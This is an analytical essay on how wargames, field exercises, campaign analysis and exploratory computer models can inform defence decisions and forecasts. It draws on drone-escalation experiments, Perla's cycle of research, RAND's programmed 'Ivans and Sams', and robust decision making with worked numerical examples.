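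The two versions differed in the type of aircraft, its price and whether four crew members died, so comparing them isn't enough to show which difference mattered. The note-takers' records offer some evidence that the deaths did. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, quotes a member of a drone team joking, "Where do you bury the survivors?" On a team that had lost its crew, someone said the gloves were off. A third version, in which the crew parachuted to safety, would have tested the effect of the deaths more directly.

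Real incidents offer a rough check on the games. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels whom Turkey supported. This difference is in the same direction as the effect in the games. But the level of retaliation in the games looks too high, at least for one famous case. After North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance plane in 1969, the United States sent a large force to the region but never struck. Planning cells only recommend strikes, which a president can reject.

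Even a correctly measured effect can mislead someone who wants to know the overall risk. Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make conflicts more frequent but make each one less likely to escalate. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns and halved the chance that each one escalated, escalation would become 50 per cent more common.

### A rival's artificial intelligence

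CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers had fixed the rival's moves in advance to escalate over three rounds from a diplomatic crisis to widespread conventional strikes. They randomly split the players into two groups. One group learned from its intelligence briefing how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other knew that the rival used AI, but not how much or for what.

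The groups did not differ significantly in the mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures they chose, how forceful those measures were, which parts of the rival's military network they attacked, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation in either of the later rounds. In the last round, however, players who didn't know the rival's AI capability chose stronger conventional attacks. CSIS suggests that states might escalate to test a rival whose algorithms they don't understand. That hypothesis is worth testing again, but the difference in attacks was the only significant result among about six comparisons. If the treatment had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26 per cent.

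The lack of other differences is weak evidence that none exist, because an experiment with about fifteen players in each group is likely to detect only very large effects, of around one standard deviation. The players also talked to one another before choosing, so their 29 answers were not independent. Lin-Greenberg avoided this problem by counting each team as one observation.

The design also can't support CSIS's conclusion that the results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them could only show the effect of knowing about the rival's AI. Testing the conclusion would require a comparison with a rival that has no AI, which the researchers recommend including in future games.

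### What control removes

If players' decisions must change what happens next for a game to count as a wargame, only SIGNAL clearly qualifies. Teams in the International Crisis Wargame faced the same second scenario whatever they had done in the first. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to a single scripted event, and the rival in the CSIS exercises escalated regardless of what players did.

Schneider and colleagues left out an opponent and an umpire so that they could compare teams directly, and Lin-Greenberg wanted to keep the researcher's judgement out of the results. These were good reasons, but their designs excluded the misreadings between separated teams that Schelling thought only a game could produce. Their experiments measure how people first react to a situation. In a real crisis the other side responds, and a difference in first reactions could then grow or disappear.

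SIGNAL kept opposing players, but Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the realism of a tactical wargame and the professional policymakers of a seminar game.

### The designers on prediction

Most of these researchers deny that they are predicting anything. Lakkaraju and colleagues say they aim to identify a change in behaviour when conditions change. Lin-Greenberg calls wargames "not predictive". In a joint article, Jacquelyn Schneider, Lin-Greenberg and Reid Pauly argue that games are best at explaining why outcomes occurred, not at predicting them. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover Institution explainer, takes the same position. But it also says that players should act as they would in real life, and that a game needs enough players and runs to support conclusions beyond any one session. These requirements suggest that the results are meant to apply outside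 the game.

Rachel Tecott (2022), who teaches at the Naval War College, reviewed the article by Schneider, Lin-Greenberg and Pauly in *Article Review 157* and thought the three might be underselling their method. Someone who learns what causes a behaviour should get better at predicting it, in probabilities if not with certainty.

Tecott seems to be right about effects. If Lin-Greenberg's result holds outside the game, future losses of crewed aircraft should lead to strikes more often than losses of drones, a prediction that people can eventually check. To turn it into a probability, a forecaster needs a base rate from another source, such as past incidents. Suppose 30 per cent of past shootdowns of crewed aircraft led to strikes, and the odds of a strike in experiments were a quarter as high for drones. The forecast for a drone shootdown would then be about 10 per cent, assuming the effect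 holds outside the game. The forecaster would also need a separate estimate of the chance of a shootdown, as with the chance of an invasion in the Taiwan calculation.

### Banks's objection

David Banks, the academic director of the King's Wargaming Network in London, doubts that experiments should be the model for scientific wargaming. In his 2025 presentation *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, he argues that testing causes requires strict controls and many repetitions, while most wargames have loose rules and few runs. If only experiments count as science, most wargames have no scientific value, and nobody can explain why some have been so useful. The Western Approaches games, for instance, had no control group but led to a correct idea about where U-boats were firing from.

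Banks proposes other kinds of inference that fit ordinary games better. An analyst can look for a sufficient explanation of why one game ended as it did, or work out how several factors combined to produce an outcome and what triggered them. A game can also help organise scattered facts into a framework. Banks accepts that these methods have their own requirements, including a better justification for the choice of scenario, and that one game can't serve them all at once.

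The experimenters had answered part of this before Banks raised it. Letchford and colleagues present experimental games as a complement to traditional ones. Goldblum and Reddie want controls only for games meant to answer a specific question, and accept teaching and exploratory games without them. Lin-Greenberg already combines the approaches, comparing teams across the two versions and then tracing the argument within each team, much as a historian would in a case study.

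Goldblum and Reddie say a single game can't support an analytical conclusion, while Banks thinks it can explain its own outcome. In the strait game, Blue's officers said in the debrief that they sailed on because they took the broadcast for a bluff. That is decent evidence of why they did it, although people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. It is much weaker evidence that they would have turned back without the broadcast, which a control group helps to test.

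Experimenters need Banks's kind of evidence too, because finding a difference between two groups doesn't explain why they differ. In the International Crisis Wargame, only the written plans and surveys gave any indication of whether teams with the exploit were overconfident or had merely trusted their handout. A navy that can assemble the right admirals only once can't run a controlled experiment, and its analysts would do better to explain that one game carefully than to present it as an experiment with a sample of one.

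## Combining games with analysis and field exercises

A navy that can assemble its admirals for only one game can treat its explanation of that game as a hypothesis and test it with other methods. Analysts can calculate the risk Blue took by sailing on, a squadron can try the passage at sea, and historians can look up how captains have responded to similar warnings.

Peter Perla called this the cycle of research. *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis* (Perla and Branting, 1986), a memorandum for the US Navy, used the phrase before Perla's book *The Art of Wargaming*, to which people usually trace it. Perla and Branting both worked at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that serves the Navy.

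The memorandum compares three ways of studying war without fighting one. Analysts build mathematical models of physical processes, such as a sonar detecting a submarine, and calculate results from measurements. A typical campaign analyst lays out a series of battles, works out the expected result of each, and revises both sides' tactics until each side seems to be doing nearly its best. The result can look like one run of a wargame, except that the revisions have removed blunders and chance has been averaged out. Perla and Branting remark that campaign analysis has no Chancellorsvilles, referring to the 1863 battle that Robert E. Lee won by dividing an army already smaller than the enemy's.

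Designers set a wargame's numbers before play begins, such as the chance of hitting a mine in the strait game, and the game mainly produces a record of why players made their decisions. Field exercises let observers measure speed, reliability and the number of targets a crew engages, although participants don't fire live missiles at each other.

### The links

CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021) summarizes the idea on one page, with a line on what each method contributes to the other two. The strait scenario provides an example of every link between the methods.

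| Link | What it carries | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Game to analysis | Questions to explore | How many mines can Red lay in a night? |
| Game to exercise | Recommendations to try out | Sail the convoy at night |
| Analysis to game | Theories to play through | More mines will make Blue turn back |
| Analysis to exercise | Possibilities to try out | A route close to the shore |
| Exercise to analysis | The realities of operating | How long a passage really takes |
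| Exercise to game | Practical limits | Crews can't sail every night |

Later versions of the cycle add evidence from outside the three methods. *Gaming the GIG* (Perla, Lopez and colleagues, 2005), a CNA briefing adapted partly from Perla's book, adds historical research and reconstructions of real events. *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (Perla, 2022) includes real operations and history from the outset, and also applies the cycle to teaching officers. These additions matter for forecasting because only real events can show that all three methods are wrong in the same way.

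### One question, once round

Perla and Branting give the example of finding out whether aircraft carriers could operate usefully in certain waters against a particular type of Soviet submarine. Analysts would calculate the probability of killing a submarine before it fired at a carrier, and identify the sensors and weapons that most affected that probability. Commanders and civilian officials would then play a game in which they might have to deal with the rules for opening fire, a shortage of ships, or an enemy who saw the situation differently. Finally, the fleet would practise the operation in the same waters and measure the results.

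The memorandum acknowledges that an exercise may contradict a key assumption, but it does not specify what result would lead the Navy to abandon the idea, so a team can keep revising a bad plan indefinitely.

Suppose Blue's navy has the hypothesis that two frigates can keep the ally's refinery running by escorting a convoy through the strait every second night. The refinery uses up a convoy's cargo in two days. Before starting, the team writes down three results, any of which would make it drop the hypothesis:

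- Analysts put the chance that a convoy hits a mine above 25 per cent.
- Someone in the game finds a way to stop the convoys that Blue can't answer.
- The frigates need more than two days between convoys.

The analysts first calculate the risk from mines. The strait is 6 kilometres wide, and a mine explodes if a ship passes within 50 metres on either side, so a randomly placed mine has a 1 in 60 chance of hitting a convoy in single file. With *n* mines, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (59/60)ⁿ. Ten mines give about 15 per cent, close to the umpire's one in six. The chance stays below 25 per cent up to 17 mines, so the plan remains viable if Red lays only a few.

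In the game, Red's players lay ten mines on the first night and ten more on the second. The analysts had treated the minefield as fixed, but the additional mines raise the chance to 29 per cent. Blue responds by keeping helicopters over Red's harbour to turn back the minelayers. After a tanker burns, the player representing the shipowners refuses to send more crews until Blue's government offers to insure the ships. The plan remains viable, but it now depends on the helicopters and the insurance.

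The navy then takes two frigates and two hired tankers through a similar strait that has no mines. The passage goes well, but refuelling the frigates and resting the crews takes three days. The refinery would run dry between convoys, so the team drops the hypothesis. It can propose a new one that adds a third frigate, but it should test that plan too, because the extra ship may cause other problems.

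In *Adding Shots on Target*, Bartels (2017) separates confirmatory from exploratory research, a distinction that can help a team decide what to do after a surprise like the second night's mines. To confirm the finding, the team would check whether a real Red would lay mines every night, perhaps by studying its doctrine and past behaviour. It could also explore further by testing whether watching the harbour works in another strait. Bartels warns that a team which mistakes exploration for confirmation may stop looking before it understands the problem. She also advises changing as little as possible between stages, since changing the scenario, players and rules together makes the results hard to compare.

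Bartels describes a RAND project that used a game to check a theoretical model before programming it. The model described how a crisis might spread into space and predicted that players would act more aggressively when they felt at a disadvantage. In a short manual game, experts repeatedly did so, explaining that they needed to look strong. They also took actions purely to signal their intentions, which the model had left out, and the team decided to add them. For anyone building such a model, finding this omission is more useful than confirming the prediction. The experts behaved as predicted in a crisis the team had designed to escalate easily, but a real government might behave differently.

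### The US Navy between the wars

Advocates of the cycle nearly always cite the US Navy between 1919 and 1941. Each year the Naval War College in Newport played larger and more complex games. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar Naval Experimentation Offers Lessons Today*, the college sent the fleet its "appreciations" of the games to inform the Fleet Problem, an annual exercise involving most of the Navy's forces.

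Walker Mills, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), describes how naval leaders also relied on the college's staff to help design and assess the Fleet Problems, exercises that took months or even a year to plan. Between exercises, the college could keep experimenting in games at far lower cost. The exercises were large enough to produce a lot of experience, including more mock air attacks on ships than all sides had made for real in the First World War.

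Many of the lessons learned at sea concerned practical limits. According to CIMSEC, the older submarines couldn't keep up with the battleships, which led to faster submarines, and the fleet found it needed supply ships capable of at least twelve knots. In a game at Newport, a player could have kept a slow submarine alongside the battleships for as long as the rules allowed it. Officers who returned to the college to teach had recent experience of fleet experiments, so the people designing and umpiring the games knew about such limits.

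The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics tolerated failed designs as long as they yielded accurate information about performance, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. Staff at the Naval War College in Newport systematically collected game results and reported them to the General Board, which used them to decide what kind of fleet to build within naval treaty limits. Some of the same staff umpired the Fleet Problems and served with the war planners in Washington, according to the Hoover Institution. In 1933 an evaluator's comments on the college's "Big Game" led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan for a Pacific war. The college later moved from the Chief's office into the Navy's education system, and, in the Hoover Institution's account, nobody sought its views on new warships after that.

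Historians of the period don't agree on how much the games contributed. A post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog quotes the view that the fleet, rather than the college, worked out how to fight an air war against Japan. The credit is hard to divide because the same officers played in Newport, flew from the carriers and then went back to teach. Sharing officers helped lessons pass quickly between the college and the fleet, but it also meant that a mistaken belief about, say, how often bombs hit ships could spread from the college's tables to the umpires at sea and back.

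### From a cycle to a forecast

The cycle falls between using games only to raise questions and treating their results as forecasts. Perla and Branting write that a wargame is best used to investigate processes, "not to calculate outcomes". Yet the 2005 briefing expresses the hope that combining the methods will improve the accuracy of "our speculations about the future". These positions are compatible if the game is used to identify an event that the forecast should include, and other methods are used to estimate its probability.

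Suppose a third frigate solves the refuelling problem, and an analyst has to forecast whether at least eight of the first ten convoys will arrive without hitting a mine. If Red keeps ten mines in the water and each convoy's outcome is independent of the others, the formula gives about 81 per cent. The game showed that shipowners might refuse to sail, which would also prevent eight convoys from arriving. If records of similar crises suggest a 30 per cent chance of refusal despite the insurance, the forecast falls to 0.7 × 0.81, or about 57 per cent.

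The shipowners' refusal came up in the game, but the game couldn't supply its probability. That has to be estimated from historical records, which are sparse. In July 1987, the tanker *Bridgeton* hit a mine on the first of the US Navy's escorted convoys through the Persian Gulf, but the convoys soon resumed. This shows that a mine strike needn't end the traffic, but one incident can't establish a rate of 30 per cent or any other.

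The resulting forecast may still be bad, but people can score it, which they can seldom do with a game report. Critics can also examine where each number came from.

American military guidance is less careful about where the numbers come from. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, cites Pentagon officials who said that wargames are not predictive and that nobody should justify a major decision with a single one. It also quotes planning guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to which wargames and experiments provide "objective substantiation" and an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". A set of games can support a purchase by revealing a need, but whether the equipment would meet that need depends on how well it performs.

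### When the methods share a mistake

The main weakness of the cycle is that analysis, games and exercises can all rely on the same untested figure, so their results can agree and all be wrong. In their 1986 memorandum, Perla and Branting acknowledge that analysts, game umpires and exercise umpires all settle the results of combat with mathematical models and military judgement. There is seldom much hard data behind either, because many modern weapons have seen little combat.

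Agreement between an analysis, a game and an exercise is weaker evidence when all three share a source of error. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad convoy plan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose all three use the same table of mine damage, which has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that makes any bad plan look good. Each method's other errors are independent and bring its total chance of wrongly approving the plan to 20 per cent. The chance that all three approve it is then slightly over 15 per cent, so the second and third approvals add very little to the first.

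The misleading test results for the American air-to-air missile sent to Vietnam could have introduced the same error into all three methods. Analysts could have used the success rate from the tests in their models, game designers in their dice tables, and exercise umpires in their rules for deciding which aircraft had been shot down. The methods' results would have agreed, hiding the error until pilots fired the missile in combat.

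Exercise data can appear to confirm a table that was used to produce them. If an umpire at sea uses the table to decide that a submarine has sunk a carrier, and an analyst later records the sinking as exercise data, the table's assumption looks like a measurement. Perla and Branting advise care with exercise numbers whose origins are hard to judge. A team could go further and label each number as one that observers measured, an umpire assigned, or someone estimated.

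The problem doesn't affect every finding equally. In the strait exercise, the three-day gap between convoys came from watching crews refuel and rest, so an error in the mine table could not have produced it. Bartels hopes that the strengths of one method will make up for the weaknesses of another. That works for refuelling time, because the methods approach it differently, but not for mine damage if nobody in the programme tests a mine.

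### Who should run the cycle

In October 2019 a public argument began over why the Pentagon wasn't better at combining wargames with analysis and field exercises. In *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming* (2019), Jon Compton, a senior analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, blamed the organisations that run wargames. He complained of million-dollar games whose insights amounted to "Cyber will be very important in future warfights". Players often came away delighted, but when pressed they struggled to name anything that most of them hadn't already known. Many results also failed to hold up once analysts examined the assumptions behind them.

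Compton wanted "analytical ownership", meaning that one team designs the whole study, combines games with other methods, and explains why it got the results it did. The Pentagon had set up its own teams to work this way. In six months a team might build up to five game systems with fixed rules and play 20 to 30 games, while other analysts ran or built models "to validate or falsify game assumptions". Compton says these studies directly affected war plans and major purchases, and that no outside provider had shown any interest in doing the same.

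Perla and five CNA colleagues replied within two weeks in *Rolling the Iron Dice* (Perla, Ewell and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that some wargames were bad and that games belonged with analysis and exercises, and they recognised Compton's method as the cycle of research. But they objected to making contractors and research centres responsible for it, because these organisations depend on sponsors who choose the question, pay for the work and control access to the fleet. They thought defence leaders should be responsible instead, and pointed out that the government had run Compton's successful project. They also considered the standards of economics and physics too narrow for judging games.

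In *Can the Cycle of Research Save American Military Strategy?* (2019), Phillip Pournelle, a retired naval officer who had worked on campaign analysis in the Pentagon, largely agreed with Compton but thought the criticism too sweeping. He put more of the blame on the department's timetable, in which staffs assessed a proposed force only after the budget process had chosen it. Among other remedies, he proposed a common set of scenarios for all the services. Perla and colleagues doubted this would help much, since designers could satisfy a common scenario on paper and still pursue their favourite issues.

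Using the same scenarios across methods would make results easier to compare, but the methods would then share one more assumption. A programme would therefore need at least some studies that start from a different crisis.

The two sides disagree more about responsibility than about method. CNA's position seems stronger on who should choose the question, because a contractor can't order a fleet to sea. Compton's position is stronger on what a provider owes its sponsor, because anyone who reports a game's result can be expected to check the assumptions behind it. But Compton names none of the studies, so outsiders can't judge whether the checking worked.

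Wargames can be biased whether government teams or contractors run them. Officials told GAO that some internal teams might skew results to avoid embarrassing their sponsor, while contractors had a financial reason to please their clients. One military command suspected an aerospace company of using a wargame to promote systems it sold. An organisation that runs the cycle of games, analysis and exercises would benefit from having outsiders test its hypotheses.

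### Whether it happens in practice

Some links in the cycle of games, analysis and exercises clearly work. Vatne, Guttelvik and colleagues (2022) report that wargames in Norway exposed gaps in their knowledge of certain military operations and systems, and shortcomings in their set of scenarios, which gave analysts specific problems to work on. Pournelle describes a US Navy group that studied anti-submarine tactics through games and analysis in the 1980s. Its captains then took commands in the fleet and used the tactics there. He also credits the cycle with helping to win the Cold War, which is much harder to show. After the Cold War, he says, budget cuts and uncertainty about the main threat weakened leaders' support, and the methods became less connected.

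GAO's review covered more than 50 organisations and found that officials "uniformly" described wargames as part of a cycle of research or a campaign of learning. The Marine Corps, for example, said that a combination of games, exercises, experiments and analysis supported its decisions about which units to cut. In May 2022 GAO's staff watched a Navy game about supplying forces under attack, with over 200 participants. Its designers had used results from an earlier game in the same series and from two CNA games. This is evidence that games inform later games, but not that anyone had tested the earlier results by another method.

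The records needed for a department-wide cycle were poorly organised. The Pentagon had created a central repository for wargames in 2015, but most organisations didn't have to contribute to it, and several officials who worked on wargames didn't know it existed. The services kept data in separate systems and didn't regularly share it. The department had no master calendar of games, so commands often received requests for help at short notice. Officials couldn't effectively compare many games about the same adversary.

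The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have since carried out the three on training and qualifications for their own wargaming staff. The recommendations on sharing data, creating a calendar and assessing wargame providers remained open, and by December 2025 the department had given GAO no update on them.

GAO relied mostly on interviews and documents. It did not follow individual hypotheses from a game through analysis to an exercise, which would be the most direct test of the cycle. If the repository recorded each hypothesis, the result that would refute it, and what later studies found, the Pentagon could count how many hypotheses from its games had survived later testing and see whether any had been dropped.

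## Computer models run across many possible futures

Games, analysis and exercises are too slow to try more than a few combinations of assumptions. A computer that needed one second per game could play all 33.5 million combinations of CSIS's assumptions about an invasion of Taiwan in about 13 months, but somebody would first have to write down how each side makes decisions.

### Ivans and Sams

RAND tried running computer models across many possible futures in the 1980s. Shukiar's *Automated War Gaming* (1985) traces the project to a 1978 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Human games captured politics and surprise but were hard to repeat with a single decision changed. Analysts could rerun a simulation with any numerical input changed, but simulations left out human behaviour and often did little more than count weapons. RAND set up its Strategy Assessment Center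 to combine the two methods.

In the new system, one program calculated the fighting and others made decisions for the Soviet Union, the United States and third countries. Bennett and Davis (1984) explain in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that any or all of the players could be automated. A human team could play against a programmed Soviet leadership, or an analyst could have the computer play both sides.

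*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes building several versions of the Soviet and American leaderships, called "Ivans" and "Sams", because nobody knew how the real leaders would behave in a war between the superpowers. The analyst first wrote a short essay on a leadership's world view and temperament, then filled in a checklist of traits such as appetite for risk and willingness to use nuclear weapons. Next, the analyst sketched the leadership's main choices as decision trees and then wrote if-then rules. One rule made a particular Ivan treat NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. Other rules combined many such judgements into an overall view of how the war was going, its prospects and its risks.

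Before adopting a plan, the program tested it by running the whole simulation several days forward and then returning it to the starting point. The test relied on the program's assumptions about its opponent, which could be wrong. An Ivan that assumed its opponent was timid might choose a plan that succeeded in the test but failed in the game, although Shukiar notes that it could then revise its assumptions.

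Ivan K was an opportunist who would invade Iran if he saw an opening. He had no intention of starting a war in Europe and strongly wanted to avoid a nuclear one, but he was willing to wage general nuclear war once he thought it inevitable. Sam 5 regarded nuclear weapons as a way to prevent war, and would use a few of them in Europe to show resolve if conventional defence was failing. Together, the two descriptions show how an invasion of Iran could lead to a nuclear war that neither leadership wanted.

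One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader, while others found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues replied that the subject had specialists but no experts, since there had been very few superpower crises to learn from and no superpower wars. This is a case of deep uncertainty, which RAND researcher Robert Lempert defines as when the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences.

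With several Ivans, an analyst can test a proposed force without deciding which reviewer was right. If the force deters every Ivan, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it deters Ivan K but provokes a more fearful Ivan, the analyst has learned which question about Soviet leaders matters most. *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* (Davis and Arquilla, 1991) later made this a general rule that planners should carry at least two models of the opponent through to the decision. Davis and Arquilla thought this would work better than appointing a devil's advocate, which is often ineffective.

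If two out of five Ivans escalate, though, that 40 per cent is only a share of the Ivans RAND chose to write, not the probability of escalation.

Davis and colleagues proposed testing whether their programmed leaders usually did as well as experienced human control teams, and whether they took account of the factors that people with high-level experience considered important. They did not claim that the programs were valid in the usual sense. A program could pass both tests and still share the faults of human games, such as players' tendency to be more aggressive than real commanders. By April 1986 RAND had not yet used the programmed leaders in an applied study.

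### What a run means when nobody can check the model

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the advocates of combat simulation to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there was plenty of time for the analysis. The advocates declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

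Steven Bankes, who had worked on the Ivans and Sams, offered an answer in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). The paper separates two uses of models that people often confuse. Analysts build a consolidative model by combining what they know in one program, then use it to predict. In exploratory modeling, they run computational experiments under many different assumptions to help them reason about something very uncertain.

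Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, had already argued that models run into trouble when they can't be checked against experiments, not because they are big or badly programmed. Engineers simulate air flow and nuclear explosions with great success using enormous programs in FORTRAN, an old programming language, and they can check those programs against experiments. Nobody can stage World War III several times to check a combat model, and adding detail doesn't solve this. Bankes describes a fictional Pentagon simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, which took so long to set up that its operators could run only a few cases. It eventually became too unwieldy to use, and work began immediately on its successor.

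In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) wrote that the central models in combat analysis were "arguably almost entirely unvalidated" and that most would always remain so. But he thought people could still use them fruitfully.

According to Bankes, one run of an unvalidated model shows only that "if we assume X, then Y follows". This suggests a third way to read a wargame, besides treating it as a source of ideas or a sample of possible outcomes. On this reading, a run of the strait game shows what follows from one of many possible sets of assumptions about mines, crews, shipowners and Red's intentions. The analyst then has to find out how much those assumptions can change before the result no longer holds, and which change would reverse it.

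CSIS's invasion games fit well with the kind of argument Bankes recommends, in which a conclusion holds even when the analyst tilts the assumptions against it. Only extreme changes in China's favour reversed the games' result. Nobody has to estimate how likely each assumption is, but the conclusion has been tested only against the assumptions that the designers thought to change.

### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

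In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes presented a full procedure built on exploratory modeling, called robust decision making. Analysts normally agree on a forecast first and then choose the policy that does best in it. Robust decision making reverses the order by starting with a proposed policy and searching for futures in which it fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. The procedure has six steps:

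1. List the uncertain inputs and a plausible range for each.
2. Choose many combinations of values from those ranges.
3. Run the model once for each combination.
4. Mark the runs in which the policy misses its goal.
5. Search for a simple description of the conditions those runs share.
6. Look for a policy that fails under fewer conditions, and test it in the same way.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the work as a cycle in which decision-makers return to the start with new options until they settle on a strategy.

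Suppose a government depends on a warning service to notice a neighbour preparing to attack. The preparations are visible for four days, and on each day the service has a chance *d* of noticing them. The government wants at least a 90 per cent chance of finding out before the attack. If the days are independent, the service misses the preparations on all four with probability (1 − *d*)⁴, so the government needs

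1 − (1 − *d*)⁴ ≥ 0.9.

This holds when *d* is at least 1 − 0.1^(1/4), or about 0.44.

Nobody knows the value of *d*, so an analyst runs the model for values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The service misses the standard in 44 per cent of runs. A colleague thinks the extreme values are implausible and samples evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, and the service misses the standard in 28 per cent. The share of failures changed only because the analysts sampled different ranges, so neither percentage is a forecast. In both sets of runs, the service misses the standard when *d* is below the threshold of 0.44.

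The colleague's 28 per cent would be a probability if the colleague believed that all values of *d* from 0.3 to 0.8 were equally likely and no others were possible. Even then, it would be the probability that the service falls short of the standard, not that an attack goes unnoticed. At *d* = 0.4, for instance, the service fails the standard but still notices 87 per cent of attacks. Averaged over the colleague's range, about 7 per cent of attacks would go unnoticed, compared with 20 per cent over the full range from 0 to 1.

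The government only needs to know whether *d* is above the threshold of 0.44, which is easier to establish than its exact value. It could stage preparations on 30 days without telling the service. If the service noticed 20 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* would run from about 0.47 to 0.83, all above the threshold. The trial would be less reassuring if the neighbour hides its tanks better than the government's staff do.

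### Coverage and density

With one uncertain input, the failures all fall on one side of a threshold. Usually several inputs are uncertain, and no simple description fits the failures exactly. Suppose the analyst also doesn't know how long the preparations will be visible, and tries two, three, four, five and six days, with 200 evenly spaced values of *d* for each. Of these 1,000 runs, 470 miss the standard.

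The analyst now looks for a "box", a range for one or more inputs that captures the failures. Coverage and density measure how well a box does this. *PRIM Analysis*, a manual for the energy-planning software OSeMOSYS-RDM, defines coverage as the fraction of the interesting cases (here, the failures) that fall inside the box, and density as the fraction of cases in the box that are interesting.

| Box | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
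|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* below 0.44 | 440 | 402 | 86% | 91% |
| *d* below 0.32 | 320 | 320 | 68% | 100% |

The first box captures most of the failures but includes some successes, because a service with a low *d* can still succeed if it has five or six days. Every case in the second box fails, but the box misses nearly a third of the failures. A planner who wants to avoid surprises would probably prefer the first box, while one who wants a condition that guarantees failure would choose the second.

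With more inputs, analysts leave the search to an algorithm. A common one starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice, so that failures make up a growing share of what remains. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* gives an example with 882 runs, 89 of them of interest. The algorithm found a box of 45 runs, all of interest, so its density was 100 per cent but its coverage was only 51 per cent. The box also restricted six inputs, which makes it hard to explain to a minister. With so many restrictions and so few runs, the analyst should check the box against a fresh set of runs, since part of it may reflect chance patterns in the first sample.

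A density of 91 per cent means that 91 per cent of the sampled runs in the box failed, and different sampling would change the figure. Neither measure is a real-world probability. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the purpose as finding the future conditions that could make a policy's results unacceptable, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

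### Choosing between policies without a forecast

The government could improve its warning by placing sensors nearer the border to gain a fifth day, or by setting up a second team that watches independently and has the same chance *d* of noticing each day.

| Policy | *d* must be at least | Failures, *d* from 0 to 1 | Failures, *d* from 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, four days | 0.44 | 44% | 28% |
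| One team, five days | 0.37 | 37% | 14% |
| Two independent teams, four days | 0.25 | 25% | 0% |

The sampling again affects the percentages but not the ranking of the options. Whenever two independent teams miss the standard, so does one team with either four or five days. The analysts can therefore agree that two independent teams give the best warning, however much they disagree about *d*.

The teams might not be independent, however. If both rely on the same satellite pictures and always miss the same things, the second team adds nothing and the threshold goes back to 0.44. The fifth day lowers the threshold to 0.37 in either case, but the second team is the better choice if the teams are independent. A government that is confident they are independent should set up the second team, and one that has no idea might reasonably take the extra day.

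Probabilities matter again when each policy fails where the other succeeds. For example, if *d* is 0.3 and the two teams are independent, adding the second team meets the standard and adding the extra day doesn't. If *d* is 0.4 and the teams share their mistakes, the extra day meets it and the second team doesn't. A government that can adopt only one of these policies has to judge, at least roughly, which situation is more likely. Robust decision making reduces the number of probabilities people have to agree on, but it can't always eliminate them.

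### What games and models can give each other

A model contains only the moves and mechanisms that its builders put in, but players in a game can do things the builders left out. In a game about the warning service, a duty officer might spot the tanks on the second day and report them to a minister who is certain that the neighbour is bluffing and takes no action. The formula counts spotting the tanks as success, so it does not include the possibility that the minister ignores the warning.

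The analyst can add a chance *h* that the minister dismisses every report. The probability of a useful warning becomes (1 − *h*)(1 − (1 − *d*)⁴). If *h* is 5 per cent, *d* must be at least 0.52 instead of 0.44. If *h* is above 10 per cent, no value of *d* is high enough, so better sensors can't bring the service up to the standard. The game showed that the model should include *h*, but it didn't measure its value.

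Games have supplied mechanisms like this in practice. RAND's game about conflict in space showed that the team's model needed to include signalling. According to War on the Rocks, the team held the game first because a program able to examine thousands of cases would be expensive to build and run. *Blind Modeling the Peace Game* (Clancy, Gawrys and colleagues, 2024) started from a game that had no model. Four observers with no training in the game watched 30 US officials spend two days on crises in an invented African country, then drew a diagram of causes and effects. Part of the diagram shows players gradually learning how the country's problems interacted, but losing some of this understanding as they tired. This mechanism could plausibly operate in a real embassy too, though it comes from one game and the observers had not yet turned the diagram into a simulation.

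A model can help a game designer decide what the players should spend their time on. If *d* is 0.8, the service notices 99.8 per cent of attacks within four days, so a game about raising *d* to 0.9 would be a poor use of the players' time. The minister's behaviour matters much more, and a player can take that role. *Models of Models*, by Mittal, Demarest and colleagues, uses a case study of fully mobilising the US Army to argue that a fairly simple game and a fairly simple simulation can together produce a detailed simulation. Models can also help designers set a game's starting conditions and check its rules.

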